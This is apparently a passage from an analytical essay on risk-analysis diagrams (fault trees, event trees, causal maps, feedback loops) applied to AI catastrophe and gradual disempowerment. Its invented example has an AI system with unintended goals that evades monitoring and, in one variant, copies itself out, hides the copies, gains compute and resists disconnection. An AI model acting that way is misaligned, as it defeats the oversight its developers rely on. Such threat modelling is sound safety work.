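In *A Statistical Comparison of Three Root Cause Analysis Tools*, Doggett (2004) compared the fishbone diagram, the current reality tree and the interrelationship diagram. To make an interrelationship diagram, a group draws arrows between factors and counts how many lead into and out of each. American undergraduates worked in groups of ten to thirteen and used each tool on a different problem, a week apart. Of the 107 who started, 72 provided complete data.

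The students saw no difference in how well the tools found causes. They rated the fishbone and the interrelationship diagram as much easier to use than the current reality tree, by more than one standard deviation. But they produced better diagrams with the current reality tree.

| Tool | Average time | Did groups identify a root cause? | Was it specific and reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbone | 26 minutes | Seldom | In one group only |
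| Interrelationship diagram | 26 minutes | Mostly | Mixed |
| Current reality tree | 30 minutes | Mostly | In over half the cases |

Groups using the interrelationship diagram often picked the factor with the most outgoing arrows and thought no further. Anyone who looks for the crux of an AI scenario by counting arrows risks the same mistake. Groups using the current reality tree were uncomfortable and made many drawing errors, but they reached better answers.

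This is encouraging for Goldratt's method, but the evidence is weak. With groups of that size, there would have been only about nine groups, so "over half" may be five or six. The facilitators helped more often with the current reality tree, which may have improved its results. A cause counted as "reasonable" if it would seem rational to someone who did not know the problem, so the study tested plausibility rather than truth. Doggett concluded that the study could not identify the best tool.

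The evidence from companies is weaker than it looks because it comes from published accounts. Mabin and Balderstone (2003), in *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*, analysed over 80 successful applications and found significant improvements in operations and finances. They searched extensively for reports of failure and found none. No method succeeds every time, so the most likely explanation is that companies and consultants seldom publish their failures. A related thesis, *Examining the theory of constraints*, drew on case studies and published reports, which would have the same bias. The results also concern Goldratt's whole approach, including production scheduling, so they can't show what the trees contributed. A later review, *The theory of constraints thinking processes* (2008), focused on the diagrams but also drew on published work, from 1994 to early 2006.

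### The dispute over causal maps and framing

The best-known experiments on causal maps in management tested whether they reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or losses. In *Breaking the frame*, Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) gave final-year management students a detailed strategic problem, worded positively for some and negatively for others. Half drew a causal map of the problem before choosing, and half afterwards. The wording swayed only the students who chose before mapping. The researchers found the same pattern among senior managers given a problem that closely resembled one their organisation was facing.

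Students who drew their maps after choosing were in effect a group without maps. The experiments therefore compared mapping before a decision with no special preparation, and could not show that the arrows mattered. Wright and Goodwin (2002) made this argument in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*. They reported that simply encouraging undergraduates to think harder also removed the bias, and that people with managerial experience did not show it even without such encouragement.

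The original team, Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues, replied in the same journal with *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making* (2002). They said that the supposedly simple alternative was really a decision-tree approach, that it failed to remove the bias and that it confused people. They also used their critics' data to argue that the original problems had been realistic enough.

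If the reply is right, causal maps did better than one rival procedure. But in other framing experiments, people who had to justify their choice in writing, or list the advantages and disadvantages first, also showed less bias or none. Much of the benefit probably comes from making people think about a problem before they commit to an answer, just as outlines did nearly as well as argument maps in the teaching experiments. It therefore makes sense to map an AI scenario before stating how likely it is. This benefit is modest, though, because someone who resists a loaded description may still have the causes wrong.

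### Diagnosing an event that has not happened

Goldratt assumed that people are far better at saying what is wrong than what is right, so the procedure starts with symptoms. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so it has no symptoms to start from, and the analyst has to imagine the top box of the tree and often most of the boxes below it.

Some of the eight reservations are harder to apply to AI scenarios than others. Clarity, cause insufficiency, additional cause and tautology mainly require careful thought, so they work as well on an imagined event as on a late delivery. Checking causality existence and predicted effects, however, means observing the world, and Balderstone requires a valid cause to be measurable and observable. Arrows in the last steps of an AI scenario cannot meet that standard, and a group may accept one because it sounds plausible, the weakness that Tversky and Kahneman's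 experiments exposed.

Searching for a core problem could also do harm. In a troubled factory, many symptoms may well share one cause, and fixing it saves effort. An analyst who expects the same of AI may trace every route to catastrophe back to, say, competition between companies, and stop looking for routes that would exist without it.

These difficulties also apply to the future reality tree, even though it deals with events that have not yet happened. A manager who adopts an injection soon finds out whether deliveries improve and can redraw the tree if they don't, but nobody could redraw a tree after human extinction. The method's supporters say it can handle any kind of problem if its users bring the knowledge of people closely involved, but nobody yet has direct experience of permanently losing control of a highly capable AI system.

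These trees are therefore most useful for the early steps of a scenario, where people can already observe whether companies shorten their tests under pressure, whether reviewers read what they approve, and whether warnings lead to action. For the later steps, the trees can show which assumptions are missing but not whether the assumptions are true.

### A causal map of existential catastrophe

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, drew one of the earlier causal maps in this field. *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* (MichaelA, JustinShovelain and David_Kristoffersson, 2020) begins with a chain of six boxes: someone develops hazardous information, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen; the information spreads; someone uses it; a harmful event follows; civilisation collapses; and the collapse becomes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction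 or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

They then add three arrows that skip steps. Military scientists could release a pathogen they had developed themselves, so the information need not spread. A laboratory accident could cause harm before anyone deliberately used the discovery. A severe enough event could cause extinction without civilization collapsing first. In Goldratt's terms, each arrow shows that a step that seemed necessary is not necessary. Each also shows where a safeguard would fail. Seed banks, for instance, help survivors rebuild after a collapse, so they would not help if the event left no survivors.

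The invented AI story follows the accident route in Convergence's diagram, because its system works inside the company and the diagram defines "implementation" as use in the outside world. Rules about publishing research or releasing models would therefore do nothing to prevent the accident, but better security and control inside the laboratory might. A reader of the prose version could easily miss this.

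Green arrows in the diagrams also show which steps each kind of intervention targets. Changing what researchers publish takes effect early in the chain, while developing treatments quickly takes effect after the first harm. Refuges can help prevent a collapse or help people recover from one. Two further starting points, natural events and other risky human actions such as nuclear war, join the map at the harmful event.

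But these arrows represent a weaker causal relation than Goldratt's. The one from collapse to existential catastrophe means only that a collapse can lead to one, since civilisation might recover. Almost every arrow would fail the test of cause insufficiency, because the diagrams leave out the conditions under which one step leads to the next. That is acceptable in an overview, which is what MichaelA and colleagues say they are offering. Still, two people could accept the whole map while one thinks catastrophe likely and the other thinks it nearly impossible.

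A reader who asked how to compare two researchers' diagrams of the same risk was told that a missing arrow would stand out, but that people who drew the same arrows would have to discuss how likely each step was or put numbers on them. The diagrams alone could not show whose view was better. Another reader had drawn a map of all global risks, found it hard to follow, and recommended maps with fewer than ten elements. But small maps can also mislead. *Causal Power*, a more recent proposal for mapping AI scenarios, warns that a tidy set of pathways can suggest more certainty than the evidence justifies.

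The Convergence diagrams were not meant for slow catastrophes or feedback loops, and some accounts of AI risk depend on both. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" route, in which smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A single box cannot represent the harmful event in the accumulative route. The map would need a box for society's resilience, arrows into it from many smaller harms, and an arrow back to those harms, because weaker institutions are less able to prevent the next one.

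## Finding the routes to a catastrophe: fault trees and event trees

Engineers who build missiles and reactors need a stricter diagram than a causal map. Serious accidents often result from several small failures at once, and engineers have to know which combinations are enough to cause one. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault tree analysis* (2015). The method became widely known through the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which combined fault trees with event trees to estimate how likely a reactor core was to melt.

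### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst asks what would directly cause it, asks the same about each answer, and stops at basic events, which the analysis doesn't need to explain further. Gates connect events to their direct causes. With an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes below it happen, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough.

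The invented story about the AI research system needs one gate of each kind:

- Catastrophe happens if all of these are true (AND):
  - The system has goals the developer did not intend (B).
  - The system keeps running, for either of these reasons (OR):
    - Monitoring does not reveal the goals (C).
    - Monitoring reveals them, and the developer runs the system anyway (R).
  - Nobody can restore control afterwards (D).

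A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {B, C, D} and {B, R, D}, and each is a separate route to the catastrophe. B and D appear in both, so preventing either would block every route in the tree. Engineers worry most about very short cut sets, since a set with one member means a single failure can bring down the whole system.

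The story is missing two premises, that the goals are harmful and that the system has the means to pursue them. If the analyst adds these premises, they go under the AND gate and appear in every cut set.

Analysts can draw the same logic in more than one way, as the University of Nottingham's *Fault tree analysis presentation* points out. For example, the story's tree could have an OR gate at the top, with one branch for B, C and D and another for B, R and D. It would look different but have the same two cut sets. Two people who have drawn different trees of an AI scenario can therefore compare the cut sets to see whether they disagree about the routes or only about how to draw them.

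### Running the story forwards

Jackson and colleagues explain that a reactor's event tree might start with a loss of coolant and branch on whether the safety systems and operators succeed or fail. A fault tree can then show how each safeguard could fail.

In the invented story, the initial event is B, which we assume has a probability of 40%. If B holds, monitoring has a 50% chance of revealing nothing. If monitoring does reveal the goals, the executives have a 30% chance of running the system anyway, so the probability of R is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. If the system keeps running, the chance that nobody can restore control is 40%. All these figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

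| Monitoring | Executives | Control | Probability | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | Get no warning | Lost | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8.0% | Yes |
| Reveals nothing | Get no warning | Restored | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.0% | No |
| Reveals the goals | Keep it running | Lost | 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 2.4% | Yes |
| Reveals the goals | Keep it running | Restored | 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 3.6% | No |
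| Reveals the goals | Shut it down | Not considered | 0.4 × 0.35 = 14.0% | Assumed not |

In the remaining 60% of cases, the system has no unintended goals. C and R are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 65%. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 10.4%.

An author who did not consider that executives might ignore a warning would leave R out. The total would then be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%, nearly a quarter lower although the danger is the same. The last row of the table leaves out a case found with the issue tree, in which a prompt shutdown comes too late. If that happened in one case in ten, it would add 1.4 percentage points and a third cut set.

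Working through the branches also helps in judging remedies. Perfect monitoring would reduce C to zero, but it would increase the 2.4% that comes from R, because the executives would receive a warning about every system with unintended goals and would keep running 30% of them. The total would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%.

Analysts can also go wrong when they turn an event tree into a list of cut sets and calculate the total probability from the list. This is standard practice in the nuclear industry, and *Can We Trust PSA?* reports that it gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. The story shows one way this can happen. The second route requires a success as well as failures, because monitoring has to work before anyone can ignore its warning. Suppose an analyst redefines R as "the executives would ignore a warning", with a probability of 30%, and adds up the probabilities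 of the two cut sets. The total, 12.8%, is too high because it counts twice the cases in which monitoring reveals nothing and the executives would have ignored a warning anyway.

### What engineers' trees have missed

Supporters of the method rely mostly on experience as evidence that it finds hidden dangers. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), says that fault trees and related techniques have repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that even some of the best safety experts had missed. It also describes a calculation, made early in the Apollo programme, of the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. The result was so low that it discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

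The Reactor Safety Study had the opposite problem of presenting its figures with too much confidence. An official review in 1978 was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites this review and lists routes to disaster that experts in several fields had overlooked. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed what the reactor was doing. Levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage rose.

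The levees have a plausible counterpart in AI. A company that trusts its monitoring may give its AI systems more access, so that a monitoring failure does more harm. Neither cut set in the story's tree includes this effect, because D is a fixed difficulty in that tree, which the company's precautions cannot affect. The engineers in these examples also had blueprints and, usually, earlier accidents to learn from, which analysts of AI catastrophe lack.

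### Three diagrams of AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, come closest to the engineers' method. They draw a fault tree for one family of scenarios, in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds humans in every respect. The tree covers both the AI system and the people who develop and manage it. Its events include failures to give the system safe goals and failures to contain it, which means keeping it from gaining decisive power over the rest of the world. Barrett and Baum also use influence diagrams, which include decisions as well as events, to show where someone could intervene.

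The tree's structure comes from published writing on superintelligence, so it omits whatever that literature overlooks. It models containment measures built into the AI system but leaves out those that the rest of society might take. It also has no probabilities, although readers can supply their own. The invented story fits this tree only if the research system in the story counts as superintelligent. The tree doesn't cover a less capable system that could do the same damage, or a catastrophe that many ordinary systems caused together.

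*We made a map of the Doom Debate* presents a tree of a different kind, built on a rule of probability that nobody disputes. For any event E and any condition A,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A).

The 2026 research-camp team applied this rule four times. Their tree first separates futures in which AI makes the danger worse from those in which it doesn't. It then divides the AI futures by whether most of the danger comes from one system or several. It divides the single-system futures by whether the system has an internal model of the danger, and those with such a model by whether the system expects the danger to occur. Users enter their own probabilities, and the website calculates how much the total would change with each figure. For two people with different totals, it also calculates how much closer they would get if one adopted the other's figure at a given node.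 If the more pessimistic person is more optimistic than the other at that node, adopting the other's figure makes that person more pessimistic overall and widens the gap.

The team wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept. The rule guarantees this because it works for every possible A, but this also means it can't be used to decide which divisions are worth making. Readers objected that the tree leaves out how fast AI improves, whether current methods of making it safe will keep working, and whether governments will act. Several thought the questions about the system's internal model were irrelevant to their estimates. One of the team replied that in a shared structure, some parts will be essential to one person and irrelevant to another.

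The map also has no cut sets, because its branches sort futures into kinds rather than trace causes. If the system in the invented story expects the harm it will do, B, C, R and D all fit inside one box at the bottom of the map. Two people who disagree only about R would get different numbers for that box, and the map would not show why.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers more kinds of risk in less depth. It has flowcharts for six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart leads from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is capable at many tasks, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy.

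The flowcharts help identify where to place safeguards. Chin argues that little can be done early in the gradual route because people want capable AI. Protection has to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. In the sudden route, most of the protection has to come early, before anyone builds a superintelligent system. But Chin gives only one example scenario for each risk, assigns no probabilities, and warns that real risks would interact. The flowchart for sudden loss of control follows a published work of fiction in which an AI system makes bioweapons and builds drones, so refuting that one story would do little to address the general worry.

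Each of these diagrams clarifies part of the argument, but none does everything a reactor engineer would expect of a fault tree: list the routes to a catastrophe, show what each requires and estimate how much each contributes to the risk. Jackson and colleagues find that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritize or how much risk to accept.

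### The car that would not start

All three diagrams omit routes, and the best-known experiments on fault trees suggest that readers often don't notice such omissions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the experiments in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* gives the main figures.

College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. All the students read a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

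Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group with a shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" with full adjustment | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
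| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students made only about 16% of the necessary adjustment. They spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study replicated the result and also found, more importantly for forecasting, that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

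With the same three branches missing, the mechanics made about 41% of the full adjustment, compared with 16% for the students. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which understates the difference a little. A later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

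Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of the 1978 paper, also reports experiments that changed the tree without removing anything. Adding detail beneath the branches made little difference. But when the experimenters split one branch into two, people gave the pair a larger share than the single branch received.

The groups were small, and the experimenters compared the groups' estimates with one another, not with records of real breakdowns. The results therefore show that estimates depend on how the tree is drawn, but not which drawing gives the right answer. Even when both groups saw the full tree, the students attributed 26% of failures to the battery, while the mechanics attributed 41% to it.

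### Why people miss a missing branch

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they think of few ignition faults when the tree doesn't mention the ignition. The second is ambiguity. A driver who thinks of a loose cable might reasonably count it under "battery" if the tree has no better branch, so some of the missing share moves to that branch for a good reason. The third is credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree was competent and would have included anything important.

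Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's supposed source was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and unclear categories made it worse. Credibility accounted for none of the error, even though people had definite ideas of what a credible tree should look like. A disclaimer that an AI scenario is only one analyst's view may therefore do little good, because readers need help thinking of the missing routes.

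Experience might help analysts judge whether a fault tree is complete, but analysts of AI catastrophe have little of the right kind. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of complete and incomplete trees for similar problems. Experts can learn from such cases only if they see enough of them and find out which judgements were right. A mechanic sees many cars and usually learns what was wrong with each, but analysts of AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

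### Why listing more routes raises the total

The split branch is an example of the unpacking effect, which doctors have also shown. When researchers asked doctors about a patient and named a few of the illnesses that would otherwise have fallen under "none of the above", the doctors gave those illnesses and the remainder a higher combined probability than they had given "none of the above" as a single category.

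The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of A reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, so the parts together have at least as much support as the original description, and usually more. People then judge A to be more probable, whereas naming the parts of B leads them to judge A less probable.

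Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" a support of 9, which makes the probability of catastrophe 10%. If a writer replaces the first description with three named routes, each with a support of 0.6, their combined support is 1.8 and the probability rises to 1.8 / 10.8, or about 17%. Suppose another writer keeps the first description as it was but describes several ways people could keep AI safe, raising the support for the second description to 14. The probability then falls to 1 / 15, or about 7%. Neither writer has said anything false, and the reader may not have learned any new facts.

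The error grows when people judge each route separately. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) notes that someone judging one possibility lumps all the others together, which reduces the apparent support for those others. If a reader compares a bioweapon attack with "everything else", then does the same for a cyberattack and for loss of control, each route will seem more likely than it should, and the three estimates will add up to too high a total.

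Experts can make this mistake about their own subjects. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of his 2005 book, explains that experts usually rated three possible outcomes, and their ratings had to add up to a fixed total. Open-minded, self-critical experts ("foxes") forecast better than more doctrinaire ones ("hedgehogs"), according to LeCompte in another review, *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock also asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and of Japan. As they imagined each possibility more fully, they found it more likely, until their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, perhaps because they could take more possibilities seriously and so had more to overrate.

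These results make it hard to interpret one of the doom map's successes. The team had given little thought to powerful, well-meaning AI systems that cause a disaster by mistake. They noticed this route when they divided up the possible futures, and they came to consider it significantly more likely. They may have found a real gap in their thinking, or they may have raised their estimate only because the route now had its own branch, as people tend to do with almost any possibility.

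### Drawing a tree that does not steer its reader

Missing branches lower estimates and extra branches raise them, so someone can move a forecast in either direction by changing the layout. In the invented story, an author who worries about AI might split R into three reasons for ignoring a warning: a rival, customers who depend on the system, and impatient investors. A reader who would have given R 15% might give each reason 8%, which raises the total probability of catastrophe from 10.4% to 11.8%.

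A sceptic could leave R unchanged and split D into four steps that must all happen: the system copies itself outside the company, hides the copies, obtains enough computing power to run them, and survives attempts to disconnect it. To match the earlier 40%, a reader would have to rate each step about 80% likely, given the steps before it. A reader who cautiously chose 70% for each would reduce D to 24% and the total to 6.2%, even if the two authors agreed on every fact about the company and its AI system.

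Checking that probabilities add up to 100% solves only part of this problem. Tetlock later took part in a forecasting tournament whose organisers trained some people in developing scenarios and others in probabilistic reasoning, for less than an hour a year. *Better forecasting* counts this training among the rare examples of training against bias that worked. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, which would prevent the most obvious error in the Canadian and Japanese exercises. But the students in the car experiment also had to make their figures add up to 100, and they still assigned too many failures to the visible branches. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities is another partial remedy. *Support Theory* reports a smaller unpacking effect with frequencies, but the car question asked for frequencies, out of 100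 failures, and the bias was still large.

Availability causes much of the trouble, so it makes sense to collect routes before anyone sees a tree. Each member of a group can write a private list. The group can then merge the lists and give "other" a higher probability the more routes appear on only one list. If every list contains a route that nobody else thought of, there are probably more to find. The analyst should also describe the ways things could go well in as much detail as the ways they could go badly. In the example with supports of 1 and 9, if the extra detail multiplied both by 1.8, the probability would stay at 10%.

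An analyst can also measure how much the layout matters by drawing two trees with the same cut sets, one with R as a single box and one with R split into its three reasons, and showing them to separate groups. If the groups' average totals are 6% and 12%, the layout alone accounts for a factor of two, which readers would not learn from a report that gives only one of those figures.

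## Representing feedback and interacting decisions

No event in a fault tree can be among its own causes. Competition doesn't work like that. In the invented story, the executives keep a suspect system running because a rival is a few weeks behind. The rival's executives are presumably watching too. If they respond by skipping a safety check, they get closer, and the first company comes under more pressure than before. An analyst can force this into a tree by giving each company a new box for every month, but the tree soon becomes too large to read. (Bayesian networks, which can't contain loops either, need the same workaround.)

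### Arrows that come back

Each arrow in a causal loop diagram has a sign. A plus means that when the cause rises, the effect ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it ends up lower. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, which means that a change travels round the loop and adds to itself. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means that the change works against itself. Two short lines across an arrow mark a delay.

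Take two AI companies, A and B, that each test a new model before releasing it:

- Testing at A → pressure on B (−). When A tests for less time, it releases sooner.
- Pressure on B → testing at B (−).
- Testing at B → pressure on A (−).
- Pressure on A → testing at A (−).

Four minus signs make this a reinforcing loop, so a cut in A's testing time leads to a further cut at A. The loop can also work in the other direction. If A starts testing for longer, B can too, so a truce between two companies might hold once it began.

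A second loop pulls against the first:

- Testing → accidents (−).
- Accidents → public and regulatory backlash (+, with a delay).
- Backlash → testing (+).

This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.

Some evidence supports individual arrows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that respond to a competitor's breakthrough with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's last move. They risked much less than executives do, but the result supports the arrow from pressure to testing.

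The diagram also appears to lack a loop. If pressure depends on who is ahead, a company that cuts its testing gains a lead, feels less pressure and has less reason to cut again. This loop has three minus signs, so it is balancing, although the same cut increases the pressure on the company left behind.

The backlash loop has less support. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thinks developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the public and regulatory reaction. If so, fear of a backlash could restrain companies before any accident, and the delay would be shorter than the diagram implies.

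### Same arrows, different futures

The signs show the direction of each influence but not its size, so when two loops oppose each other, someone has to add numbers to determine which will have the stronger effect.

Suppose both companies have just cut one week from their usual twelve weeks of testing. Before each new release, each company cuts a further 0.3 weeks for every week its rival has cut, while the backlash makes it restore b weeks for every week it has cut itself. If c is the current cut at each company, then

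next c = c × (1 + 0.3 − b).

The cut grows if b is below 0.3 and shrinks if b is slightly above 0.3. The table shows the cut in weeks for a weak backlash, a strong backlash, and a strong backlash that responds to the size of the cut two releases earlier. All figures are invented.

| Releases later | Weak backlash (b = 0.1) | Strong backlash (b = 0.5) | Strong but late (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
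| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

With the late backlash, testing time falls at first but eventually rises above its original level. That recovery would not help if the catastrophe happened during the first few releases. A stronger reaction doesn't necessarily help either. If b is 0.8 and the backlash is still late, the companies swing from a cut of 1.7 weeks to 3.2 extra weeks of testing and then to a cut of 6.2 weeks, which few people would guess from the arrows.

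In system dynamics, analysts turn a loop diagram into equations like this one and simulate them over time. Facilitators often draw the diagram together with the people who run the system, a method called group model building. But the arrows above are consistent with every future in the table, so a group's agreement on a loop diagram is weak evidence that its members know what will happen.

### Losing influence gradually

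Feedback matters most in scenarios that have no single disastrous event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these, in which no AI system has to plot against anyone. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on their earnings, account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears.

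One of the loops in their argument, drawn with signs, runs through the state:

- AI's share of the work → share of tax revenue from citizens' labour (−).
- Share of tax revenue from citizens' labour → the state's need for citizens' cooperation (+).
- The state's need for their cooperation → citizens' influence on policy (+).
- Citizens' influence on policy → rules that keep people in important roles (+).
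- Rules that keep people in important roles → AI's share of the work (−).

Two minus signs make the loop reinforcing. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as evidence for the middle arrows. These states live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. They also describe other loops. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them grow richer. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, which makes automating it more attractive.

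*Memetic Capture* (2026) traces a similar loop from culture to politics, regulation, AI adoption and back to culture, and calls culture the entry point. The diagram can't show whether this is right, because a closed loop has no starting point. The claim that the initial change comes from culture needs historical evidence.

Drawing the loops can reveal risks that Chin's flowchart of the same danger leaves out. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents, yet the flowchart is a straight line. Its suggested safeguards include meeting people's economic needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that state support could backfire, because citizens who live on state payments lose economic leverage over the state, while the state gains leverage over them. The payments may still be worth making, but an analyst who uses only the flowchart would not see that they might weaken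 the people they are meant to protect.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback. Jedlička finds a slide into powerlessness without serious opposition implausible, because societies notice what is happening to them and people organise, protest and fight. The objection is important but overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and even revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them, because companies could replace strikers and states could predict and suppress unrest. In their account, the balancing loops exist but lose strength. The crux is therefore whether people will mobilise while the economy and the state still need them, and neither side has the figures to answer that.

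Jedlička also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a solvent bank. A diagram of this effect would need an arrow from forecasts of AI to the events they forecast. The diagram would not necessarily show a safer world, because the conflict that stopped the slide could itself do great damage.

Turning such loops into equations is easiest on a small scale. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI system. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The loop arises because ε rises when the person uses the advice and falls when they don't, so following the advice makes them more likely to follow it again. The model leaves out a third response, in which someone learns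 from the advice but makes a different plan. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose another road. Equations make an omission like this easy to find. Scaling up is much harder, and Jackson and colleagues report that current risk models can't handle the number of variables and changing interactions that AI risk involves.

### The case against chains of events

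Some engineers think event chains mislead people even in the industries that invented them. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argues that fault trees and event trees encourage people to look for direct, linear causes and miss the conditions that made an accident likely.

Leveson's example of slow deterioration is the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The immediate trigger was that someone left out a safety disk while washing pipes. But the company and its Indian subsidiary had already stopped using refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff, and a similar leak had happened the year before. No single decision made the plant dangerous. Leveson argues that by December 1984, some other slip would have set off the disaster if this one hadn't.

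People who agree on the events can still disagree about what connects them. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. "R" was the code for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a crew that didn't check the entry, charts that didn't match the computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence and suggests a different remedy. The same is true of the invented story, where the executives receive a warning and keep the system running. An analyst could attribute their decision to greed, a badly written report or confusion over who had the authority to order a shutdown.

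Leveson's third objection concerns accidents in which no component fails. The components of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander worked as their designers had specified, but the way they interacted caused both craft to be lost. Adding a backup, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, doesn't fix this problem and may make it worse. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the backup.

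Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment, the combination of fault trees, event trees and probabilities used for reactors, had answered similar criticisms from another engineer, Jack Crawford. Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), in *From Our Readers*, a letter to a safety journal, agree that most assessments consider only whether equipment runs. But an assessment can also include equipment that runs without doing its job, and many nuclear assessments do. An example is an air conditioner that runs but fails to cool the control room. They say that failure data from a plant already reflect how well its managers run it, and that if the staff grow complacent, the assessment's assumptions no longer hold and whoever keeps using it is to blame.

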